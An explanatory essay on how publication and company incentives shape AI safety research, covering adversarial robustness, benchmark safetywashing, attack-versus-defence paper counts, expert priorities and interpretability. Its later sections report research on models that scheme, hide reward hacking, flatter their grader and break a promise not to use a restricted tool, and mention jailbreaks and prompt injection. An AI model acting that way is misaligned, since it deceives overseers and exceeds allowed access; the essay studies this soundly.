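In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no compelling example of a real attacker who needed an altered image to be indistinguishable from a particular original. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can try many pictures and make obvious edits, as long as people can still see what the picture shows. A defence tested only against imperceptible changes could therefore rank higher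 without stopping anyone who had a reason to attack.

Many of the scores were also wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that ICLR had accepted that year. Seven worked largely by confusing the usual method of searching for attacks, without making the model much more robust. Using better searches, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The inventors of those defences kept their publications, because a conference rewards the score a paper reports during review, and the refutation comes later.

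By 2025, several leading robustness researchers were openly pessimistic. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando and colleagues, 2025) described slow progress even on small image perturbations, which it called a toy problem. It warned that another decade of work, now on language models, might also fail to produce meaningful progress. Later that year, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences for language models. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

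The best argument for the image research is that its narrow rules made these failures visible. Researchers agreed on what counted as a successful attack, so Athalye and colleagues could show conclusively that a defence had failed. The narrow rules also let researchers prove guarantees for some models, which is much harder when an attacker can do anything. Rando and colleagues complain that researchers now study language-model problems that are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate, which is almost the opposite of Gilmer's complaint. A toy problem is also a reasonable place to start, because a field that cannot protect a small image classifier against tiny changes is unlikely to protect a chatbot against an attacker who can type anything.

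Publication incentives would explain the narrow focus well, but neither critique shows that they caused it. Gilmer and colleagues compared the attackers in papers with real attackers, but they did not compare the careers of researchers who studied realistic attackers with those of researchers who studied unrealistic ones. Researchers could have chosen the image problem because it was easy to study, or because they wanted to know why networks make such strange mistakes.

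### Benchmark gains that track general ability

Reviewers can easily understand a better score on a safety benchmark, such as a test of honesty or fairness, but the score may have risen simply because the model is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* measures the extent to which common benchmarks allow this.

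They collected dozens of language models' scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning and put the scores on a common scale. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests that best captured the differences between models. Each model's value on that combination was its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

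The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for both ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which uses questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. For calibration, meaning whether a model is as confident as it ought to be, the results differed greatly between two common measures. The Brier score had a correlation above 0.9, partly because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. The other measure, which covers only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of about 0.2. On WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models were less safe, with a correlation close to −0.9.

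Suppose a company announces a safety method along with a larger model, and the score on a truthfulness test rises from 50 to 60. If other models as capable as the larger one average 58, the method accounts for perhaps two of the ten points. A reviewer who sees only the company's two scores would credit the method with all ten.

Later work has tried to test honesty separately from accuracy. For *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues first asked a model a neutral question to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. They counted a model as dishonest only if it contradicted its own belief, so being sincerely wrong did not lower its honesty score. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, a difference that a test like TruthfulQA, which measures only whether answers are true, would tend to hide.

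A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capabilities. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know how often its answers are false, whatever the reason. Researchers also have to measure truthfulness to find out whether it improves as models become more capable, which would be good news. The correlation matters more to a funder choosing between research projects, because a property that improves anyway needs less funding. But the correlation only describes the models in the sample, and it could weaken in later models or if a developer trained directly for one property.

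The study shows that authors have an opportunity to pass off a gain in capability as a gain in safety, and that reviewers may not notice. It does not show that authors choose benchmarks that correlate with capability for this reason, or that conferences are more likely to accept papers that use them. An author could report such a benchmark in good faith because everyone else does, and a reviewer could ask for it for the same reason.

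### Striking failures and the shortage of defences

An attack paper needs to show that at least one way of breaking a system works, while a defence paper has to persuade reviewers that no realistic attack will work, and preferably that the defence doesn't make the system slower or less useful. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that this difference makes attacks easier to publish. Each new model gives attackers a fresh target, and a surprising failure makes a better story than a gradual improvement in protection. Building a defence may also require engineering on a company's own systems, which academics can rarely do.

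Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy research and, after removing duplicates, classified 644 as attacks and 518 as defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The gap opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021. Counts from another 21 surveys gave an average ratio of 2.15 to 1.

Both ratios are sensitive to which reviews are included. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers. One review, about attackers who can query a model but not look inside it, cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Without that review, the totals are nearly equal, at 615 and 558. Leaving out a review of provable defences instead gives 768 and 401. The overall ratio therefore depends a great deal on which topics happened to have a review.

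The figure of 2.15 exaggerates the imbalance between attack and defence papers because it is an average of ratios. If one survey cited twice as many attacks as defences and another half as many, their average ratio would be 1.25, even though the two balance out. On average, the surveys that reported each number cited about 42 attack papers and 29 defence papers, a ratio of roughly 1.4.

Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 189 to 90 at security conferences, and by an even larger ratio at computer vision conferences. But NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where much technical safety work appears, all leaned slightly towards defences, with between 0.82 and 0.95 attack papers for each defence paper, so the count doesn't support the idea that attacks crowd out defences at these three conferences. The image research suggests that machine-learning reviewers have been quite willing to accept defences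 with good scores, including many that later failed.

Attack research also has strong justifications. Nobody can defend a system without knowing how it fails, and a defence that no one has seriously attacked gives false confidence. Some attack studies show that a threat is weaker than earlier papers claimed. Zhang accepts this but replies that researchers have already studied several areas thoroughly, and that the gap between attack and defence work widened as the field grew, when the need for early exploration should have been shrinking. The shortage of defences may also be smaller than published papers suggest, because companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret.

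Zhang infers the role of incentives from the counts and from the different standards that attacks and defences have to meet. The counts include only papers that later reviewers chose to cite, so they cannot show how many attack and defence papers were submitted or what share of each was accepted. If researchers submit more attack papers because attacks are quicker to produce, a conference that treated both kinds equally would still publish more attack papers. ICLR publishes rejected submissions with their ratings, so someone could test this by comparing the acceptance rates of attack and defence papers.

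## Which safety topics fill the conferences, and do they match expert priorities?

A 2026 classification sorts every AI safety paper at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS by topic, including papers on subjects other than attacks and defences. In a separate survey, experts said which research areas are important and would benefit from more money. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of whether the leading conferences publish the work that experts most want done.

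### Sorting 55,794 papers

The classification covers the 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four groups: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety group covered work on the most advanced models and on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepSeek then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics.

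It found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total. Between 2019 and 2026, their number rose from 9 to 999 and their share from 0.3% to 8.3%, even though the 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS.

| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training (teaching models to behave as intended) | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
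| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |
| Six other topics | 75 | 3.2% |

The four largest topics account for 73% of the papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring and work on deception all started with almost no papers.

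Some of the numbers are small partly because each paper has only one topic. A study that trains a deceptive model to test an interpretability tool might count only as interpretability, so five is probably too low a figure for papers that use model organisms. The border between safety and the neighbouring groups is also fuzzy, and another language model would no doubt have drawn it somewhat differently. But there are twelve times as many papers on interpretability as on dangerous capabilities, and only an enormous error could produce a gap that large. A broader definition of safety might even widen the gap, because general work on explaining models went into a different group.

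Most of the growth has come from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. The people who built the dataset searched each safety paper's first page and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a connection in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but in only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve. The 2026 share is more informative, because one paper more or less would change the 2019 share by 11 percentage points. They estimate that their search missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. MATS, a training programme, led 48 of the safety papers in eight years, more than any other organisation on the list.

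Many of the other authors probably work in universities, where acceptance at these conferences greatly helps a career. Unlike applicants to safety funders, they may never have had to explain how their project would reduce a risk. But the classification doesn't record why anyone chose a topic, and researchers with no safety funding may care about safety as much as anyone.

### What 53 experts thought promising

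*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed source on what the field needs, covering 105 technical research areas. The survey team invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had published on those areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who described their jobs were academics. Respondents picked the broad categories they knew and rated the areas within them.

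Each rating was a level of agreement, from 1 to 5, with a statement. For importance, the statement was that solving an area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, it was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey then combined the averages into a single score:

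promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25. These were the top five areas:

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
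| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Each score is based on the opinions of three to nine people. The top-ranked area would have come sixth if one of the three people who rated its importance had chosen 3 instead of 5. The ratings also measure how strongly people agree, not how many lives the work might save, so an area with 20 points is not twice as promising as one with 10.

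The general pattern is more reliable than the exact order. Nine of the top fifteen areas involve evaluation, detection or monitoring, while theories of why deep learning works ranked near the bottom. Finding hidden or unmeasured capabilities in models ranked sixth, with 16 raters who agreed unusually closely. O'Brien and colleagues ranked only 76 areas because the other 29 had too few ratings. The unranked areas include everything in fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability, so the survey can't show whether those fields deserve more attention.

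### Where papers and priorities differ

The two sets of categories don't match exactly, but most of the large conference topics have a fairly close counterpart in the survey.

| Conference topic | Share of safety papers | Closest survey areas, with rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28.2% | Validating and applying methods, 13th; foundations, 55th; feature and circuit analysis, 60th |
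| Alignment training | 19.6% | Seven areas of training and fine-tuning, 27th to 67th |
| Adversarial robustness | 12.8% | Robustness to small perturbations, 65th |
| Red-teaming | 12.3% | Jailbreaks and prompt injections, 51st |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2.4% | Weapons-related evaluations, 2nd; cyber evaluations, 5th |
| Monitoring | 2.3% | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents, 4th |
| Multi-agent safety | 1.9% | Six areas, 7th to 18th |
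| Scheming and deception | 1.5% | Evaluations for deception and scheming, 3rd |
| Model organisms | 0.2% | Model organisms, 22nd |

Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, multi-agent safety and deception correspond to areas that the surveyed experts placed near the top. There were 187 papers on these four topics combined, less than a third as many as on interpretability. There were 298 on adversarial robustness, although the experts placed its closest counterpart near the bottom.

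The papers go back to 2019, so the older ones could not have been influenced by priorities that experts expressed in 2025. This limits the comparison only somewhat, because most of the papers are recent. Even if all 55 papers on dangerous capabilities had appeared in 2026, they would make up only 5.5% of that year's 999 safety papers. The same calculation gives a maximum of 5.3% for monitoring.

The table has no category matching the survey's top area, predicting which abilities emerge as models grow. The classifier probably put most papers on that subject under general capabilities, so the conferences may still publish many of them.

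Two documents from 2026 broadly support the survey's emphasis on evaluation and monitoring. In one, the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues write that better evaluations of dangerous capabilities may be critical within months, and warn that developers do not yet train AI agents to deal with agents that compete with them or attack them. But they are more favourable to research on attacks than the survey is. They cite a competition that found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 deployed AI systems, and they call for better defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Their report does not rank its topics, so it cannot support the order of the survey's priorities.

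In the other document, *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had 14 workshop participants from industry, government and civil society score possible priorities, and asked seven more experts how difficult each would be. Sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance, rules for what AI agents may do ranked third, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh. Setting standards for red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. These rankings fit the survey respondents' preference for practical checks on models, but they don't show how experts would rank interpretability, which was largely outside the document's scope.

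Neither comparison is fully independent. Buck Shlegeris co-authored the security agenda and also gave feedback on the survey. Three of the agenda's other authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and audits, and Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that several of their recommendations could expand its market. RAND, the research institute that helped produce the agenda, had independent reviewers check for such bias.

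The agenda also shows why a priority may not lead to many papers. A strategy for deterring governments from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, and a shared library of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Neither would fit well at a conference like NeurIPS, though some other items, such as training AI to write more secure code, would. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the most important priorities tend to require either large-scale action by institutions and governments or deep technical research.

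### What a count of papers leaves out

A topic may have few conference papers because researchers publish the work elsewhere. The classification leaves out workshop papers, preprints that never reached one of the three conferences, company reports, forum posts and papers from security conferences, which are a natural venue for work on cyberattacks. Much of the work on dangerous capabilities takes place in AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes, and some of the results would be unsafe to publish in full. Only three of the 2,328 papers were mainly about biological risk, but that count is a poor measure of the effort devoted to the subject.

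Papers also vary in cost, and Bo and colleagues' interviews suggest that studies with human participants can be far more expensive than computational ones. Uplift studies need participants, so a few papers on dangerous capabilities could represent a large investment. If we measured research in money or working hours, the gap between the topics might be much smaller or disappear.

The survey suggests which topics should get more of the field's effort, but not how large a share each one needs. The tractability question was about an extra $10 million, which goes further where few people have worked. A topic can therefore rank highly because it is neglected, then fall once funding arrives. A high-ranking topic may also need less work if its results can be reused. For example, a developer can use one good evaluation on many models, although it will eventually need a harder test.

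These limits make it hard to say whether the field's effort is misallocated, and if so, how badly. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that the leading machine-learning conferences publish relatively little on several topics that experts consider promising. Possible reasons include publication incentives, cost, secrecy and limited access to models.

### Why interpretability suits a conference paper

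Experts disagree strongly about interpretability. They ranked one kind of interpretability research 13th and another 60th, but the classification does not show how many of the 657 interpretability papers belong to each kind. Whether the topic is too popular therefore depends partly on which kind of research those papers contain.

Sparse autoencoders, the networks that break up a model's internal activity into separate features, show why this research fits the conference format. Let x be the list of numbers that represents a model's activity at one point. The autoencoder tries to rebuild x from a large stock of fixed patterns, d1, d2 and so on:

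x̂ = f1·d1 + f2·d2 + …

Each f is the strength of one feature, and it is never negative. Training a basic version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + …)

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalises the network for using many features at once, because shorter lists of features are easier for people to understand. Raising λ reduces the number of features used but increases the error. A researcher can plot the error against the number of features, propose a new kind of autoencoder, and show that it makes smaller errors with the same number of features.

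Reviewers can grasp such a result at a glance, and the work needs no secret data, since anyone can download a suitable model. Much the same conveniences made tiny changes to images a popular problem. They probably help explain why interpretability has produced so many papers, but curiosity about how models work, or a hope of making them safer, would also explain it.

Scores that work well in a paper don't always show whether a method is useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by researchers who tested sparse autoencoders, warns that reducing reconstruction error may not make them better at practical tasks. Another common score measures how easily, on average, people or models can explain a randomly chosen feature. If 90 of 100 features are easy to explain but the other ten account for half of all feature activity, this average would suggest that we understand 90% of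 the activity, when the true figure is closer to 50%.

### Google DeepMind's test

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards). They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, which are much simpler. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal activity, with weights learned from labelled examples.

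They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some requests only looked harmful, such as one for synonyms of words in a dangerous-sounding text. A detector that reacted only to alarming words would have got these wrong.

The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not learn the training examples. One using about 20 features learned them but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity than on the original, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information the task required.

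The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues notice that the harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently, which a detector could have exploited. The team corrected this before the main comparison. They admit that the correction may have helped the linear probes, but think they could have found the problem by other means.

They decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They still expected the method to be helpful for investigating strange behaviour in models, but this test and several negative results from other projects led them to suspect that the interpretability field was "somewhat over invested" in the method.

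This research was relevant to decisions because it changed what a leading team worked on and suggested that developers could use linear probes to monitor models with little compute. But the team published it as a collection of short reports that it did not consider a good fit for a paper, so a count of conference papers would miss it.

Conferences do sometimes publish such findings. ICML 2025 published a similar negative result by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which found that simple methods could match the autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team's early results kept looking good until they tried hard to find a strong simple method for comparison, and then the advantage disappeared. A group that had stopped sooner could have written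 a positive paper in good faith. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also notes that others had published few negative results. This could be because researchers don't submit them, reviewers don't accept them, or few people had run the tests.

The DeepMind and ICML studies are not independent, because they share authors, including Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team. But a different group has since raised similar doubts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew in advance. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real models may be easier or harder to interpret than this artificial data.

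### Important, but hard to do in two years

The experts' ratings show a similar division between understanding models and using that understanding. Validating and applying interpretability methods scored 4.38 for importance and 4.00 for tractability, and the raters agreed closely. Feature and circuit analysis, which includes much of the work on sparse autoencoders, scored 3.43 and 3.17, and raters disagreed about it more than about almost any other area. Respondents chose to rate categories they knew, so these low scores came from people who considered themselves familiar with interpretability.

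Some of the deeper questions scored very highly for importance but lower for tractability. All three people who rated the importance of understanding how language models reason gave it the maximum of 5, but its tractability averaged 3.5. Finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal averaged 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability, with eight raters. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such problems need larger programmes lasting several years.

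The tractability scores here are for spending $10 million over two years. That is a sensible standard for a funder with a small budget, but it counts against basic research. A two-year test would also have missed the benefit of the long HHMI appointments in biomedicine. A university that gave researchers enough time might be a good place to work on the questions that scored poorly.

Google DeepMind's team has moved in the other direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, it announced a shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on test tasks. It urged researchers in industry and academia to do the same. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested, in which directly adjusting the model's internal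 activity worked better than more complex methods. Nanda also told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the field's most ambitious goal, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, was probably dead.

Interpretability has nevertheless begun to inform real decisions. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers use it to supplement their tests of whether a model is aligned and to monitor models in use, but that it is still unclear whether newer techniques do better than simple ones. The field's practical branch also publishes outside conferences. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that this branch has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff, and lists the DeepMind team's forum post among its outputs.

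One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely foresee how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton could not have predicted the uses of mechanics, nor Darwin those of the theory of evolution. This is a good argument against requiring every project to have an immediate use. But, like Capecchi's story, it relies on famous successes, and a funder can't use it to decide whether interpretability should make up a quarter of the field's papers or a tenth.

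## What do AI companies reward?

Managers at AI companies influence which safety work gets done by deciding how many people and how much computing power each topic gets. Publishing can help a company recruit, but a safety researcher there may do more good by fixing a fault in training or delaying a release than by writing a paper. Companies rarely disclose how they judge individual researchers, so most of the evidence comes from what the companies publish and what current and former employees tell reporters.

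### Fewer papers, more code

In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) studied about 9,250 AI papers that came with public code. Only 4.7% of the papers written entirely by company researchers had moved from preprint to formal publication, compared with 14.3% of papers by mixed teams and 23.2% of papers by academics. Even the academic figure looks low for a field that publishes mainly at conferences, so the database may have missed many conference papers. But that would explain the whole gap only if the database missed company papers far more often than academic ones.

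Company researchers also used fewer, more prestigious venues and put more effort into presenting their code, with more examples and documentation. This fits a workplace where publishing is optional and usable software is valuable. Company researchers were freer from counting papers, but papers with at least one company author covered a narrower range of topics and combined them in more conventional ways. Houssard studied AI research in general, so safety teams may differ.

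Managers can also change what people work on. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), Google DeepMind has organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Within a year it reassigned most of the scientists behind AlphaFold, its celebrated system for predicting the shapes of proteins, including some to Gemini. One person told Fortune (2026) that when something performs badly, Google usually responds with a big reorganisation that moves computing power and priorities elsewhere.

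Safety teams have made similar complaints. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had been working on the safety of very advanced AI. Both accounts come from people who left unhappy, and they may be unrepresentative because contented employees seldom explain in public why they stayed.

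In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, AI companies would reward product value instead of papers. Researchers would therefore spend more time on safety work that improves the product and less on other safety work. But managers see the work as it happens, so they could protect a risky safety project if they wanted to.

### Three reasons for a company to study safety

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They looked on the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with certain words in the title and a first author from one of the companies. They assigned each paper to the single category that fit it best. These figures come from a corrected version, because faulty code had left relevant papers out of the first version.

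| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are safe by construction) | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
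| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | 0 | 0% |

Delaney and colleagues then asked how each topic would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. They left out the values of staff and leaders because they could not tell how these would affect the choice of topics.

Research on human feedback scores well on all three. In the standard technique, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The model then offends fewer users, which protects the company's reputation, and it produces less material that a government might prohibit. Above all, it becomes much more helpful, because it learns to respond to requests instead of just continuing the text.

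The same category includes debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person picks the winner. Debate might one day help people supervise systems whose work they cannot check, but it does little for today's products. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected companies to concentrate on the methods that would be useful soonest. A popular topic can include neglected methods, which a count of papers by topic would not show.

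Research on model organisms does badly on the same three tests. Headlines about a company deliberately building a deceptive model could frighten customers. The results might encourage new regulation, and might make a company more likely to lose a negligence case by showing that it knew how its products could go wrong. Model organisms are also simpler than the best models, so studying them seemed unlikely to improve a product. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the mapping, pointed out that the results could instead weaken the case for regulation, since difficulty creating misaligned models would be evidence that alignment is easier than people feared.

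Companies have a better reason to study evaluations, since they have promised to test their models and some governments require it. Evaluations made up 11% of company papers, while dangerous-capability evaluations made up 2.4% of safety papers at the leading conferences, although the categories and years differ. But a company that designs its own test also benefits from passing it, and Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may prefer tests that are too easy. Evaluation research can therefore mislead the people deciding whether to release a model.

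### Did the forecast hold?

Delaney and colleagues identified three topics with few or no papers where companies' incentives to do research would probably not grow much: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They thought progress might be slow without help from governments, philanthropists or academics. Model organisms were a possible exception, because Anthropic researchers had pioneered that work and might continue it anyway.

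Anthropic did continue this research. In a 2025 exercise, four teams tried to find the hidden objective of a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it did so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a replica of the model for others to study. They report that methods from the exercise informed later audits of Anthropic's production models, so the research was useful to the company.

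OpenAI is a better test, because the forecast made no exception for it. In September 2025 it published *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, a study with the safety lab Apollo Research that found behaviour consistent with scheming in several companies' leading models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues) followed in July 2026 and used model organisms directly.

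Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether a model was trying to do what people wanted or whatever would please its grader, the system that scores its answers in training. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards good behaviour. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one coding style, A, while OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed this. The measure was

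grader gap = share of style A from the first copy − share of style A from the second copy

If the first copy used style A 80% of the time and the second used it 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the model favoured the leaders' preference. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, explains that making the two preferences conflict matters because a model told only about the grader's preference might infer that users shared it.

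They applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and the gap tended to grow as training went on. In another test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. The late version's belief about what the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept its promise than the early version's did.

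The researchers used model organisms to check their method. They trained three copies of another OpenAI model to flatter the user, the grader or the company's leaders, then tested whether the method could identify whom each copy had been trained to flatter. On short programming tasks, it was right every time. A model with a known bad trait is useful for this because researchers know the answer in advance. Delaney and colleagues had considered whether companies would learn from such models how to build better products, but not how useful the models would be for checking the tools that companies use on their products.

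The forecast was therefore too pessimistic about model organisms, but less wrong than it first appears. Six of the eight people who wrote the July 2026 study worked for Apollo, and Delaney and colleagues had said that outside effort would be needed. Their prediction was also about companies' incentives, and a company may publish such work because its staff care about it, even when it has little incentive to.

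The other two predictions are harder to judge. The Singapore Consensus warned in 2026 that developers do not yet train agents to cope with hostile or competing agents, which is consistent with continued neglect of multi-agent safety. But Delaney and colleagues' count of zero was misleading from the start, because their search missed relevant Google DeepMind work, including a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents. For safety by design, they noted that a British government agency had already committed £59 million to one approach. Only a new count with the same method could show whether companies' share of work on either topic has changed.

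### Companies and universities compared

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six leading American universities. It found 383 company papers and 795 university papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, using a broader definition than Delaney and colleagues' that included bias, privacy and policy. After fractional counting, safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers on generative AI (16%) than of the universities' (12%).

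Company papers were also cited far more often, averaging 78 citations across all generative AI research, compared with 22 for university papers. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations in total than any of the six universities. If anything, the count understates OpenAI's lead, because it omits a paper on training models to follow instructions that had about 13,000 citations.

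This advantage does not necessarily mean the companies do better safety research. They have more computing power, and many researchers study or build on their models. They can also publish only their strongest results, which would raise their average.

The two groups differed in subject too. Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while universities paid more attention to ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with harms and high-stakes uses after release. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4% and 6% of each group's generative AI papers of all kinds, including those that had nothing to do with safety. Their counts work out at these rates for some of the subjects:

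| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 16 | 8 |
| Persuasion, flattery and related behaviour | 4 | 4 |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers as universities did to hallucinations and other errors, which make a product worse for the customer. They devoted about a third as large a share to misinformation, where most of the harm falls on other people. This is roughly what we would expect from Delaney and colleagues' usefulness incentive, although the company figures are based on only 24 papers on errors and 8 on misinformation.

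Strauss and colleagues attribute the neglect of harms after release to commercial incentives and a preoccupation with speculative catastrophes. Commercial incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because universities published little on these harms either. Academics may have reason to publicise the damage, but they may lack access to the records of how people use the models. Those records are held by the companies, which have little reason to draw attention to the harm.

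The 4% and 6% are rough figures. The search for medical papers looked for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could miss a paper that mentioned only patients. Whether the shares are too small is also partly a judgement about priorities. The experts whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed put evaluations of weapons-related and cyber capabilities near the top of their priorities, and much of that work has to happen before release.

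### Permission to publish

A university researcher can usually submit a paper without asking anyone outside the project. A company researcher may need approval from managers, lawyers and the communications department, and each can have reasons to refuse unrelated to the quality of the research.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan adds that the new rules included tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. The rules especially affected work that revealed valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in products. The company replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating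 its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

Most of these concerns are about competition, but safety research can fall under the same rules. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) reports that safety researchers at DeepMind, whom its author knows personally, said permission to publish and resources had become harder to get. This evidence is second-hand, and the number of researchers is unknown. The restrictions have not stopped all awkward results from being published. In 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team published its disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders, although these reflected badly on a research method rather than a Google product.

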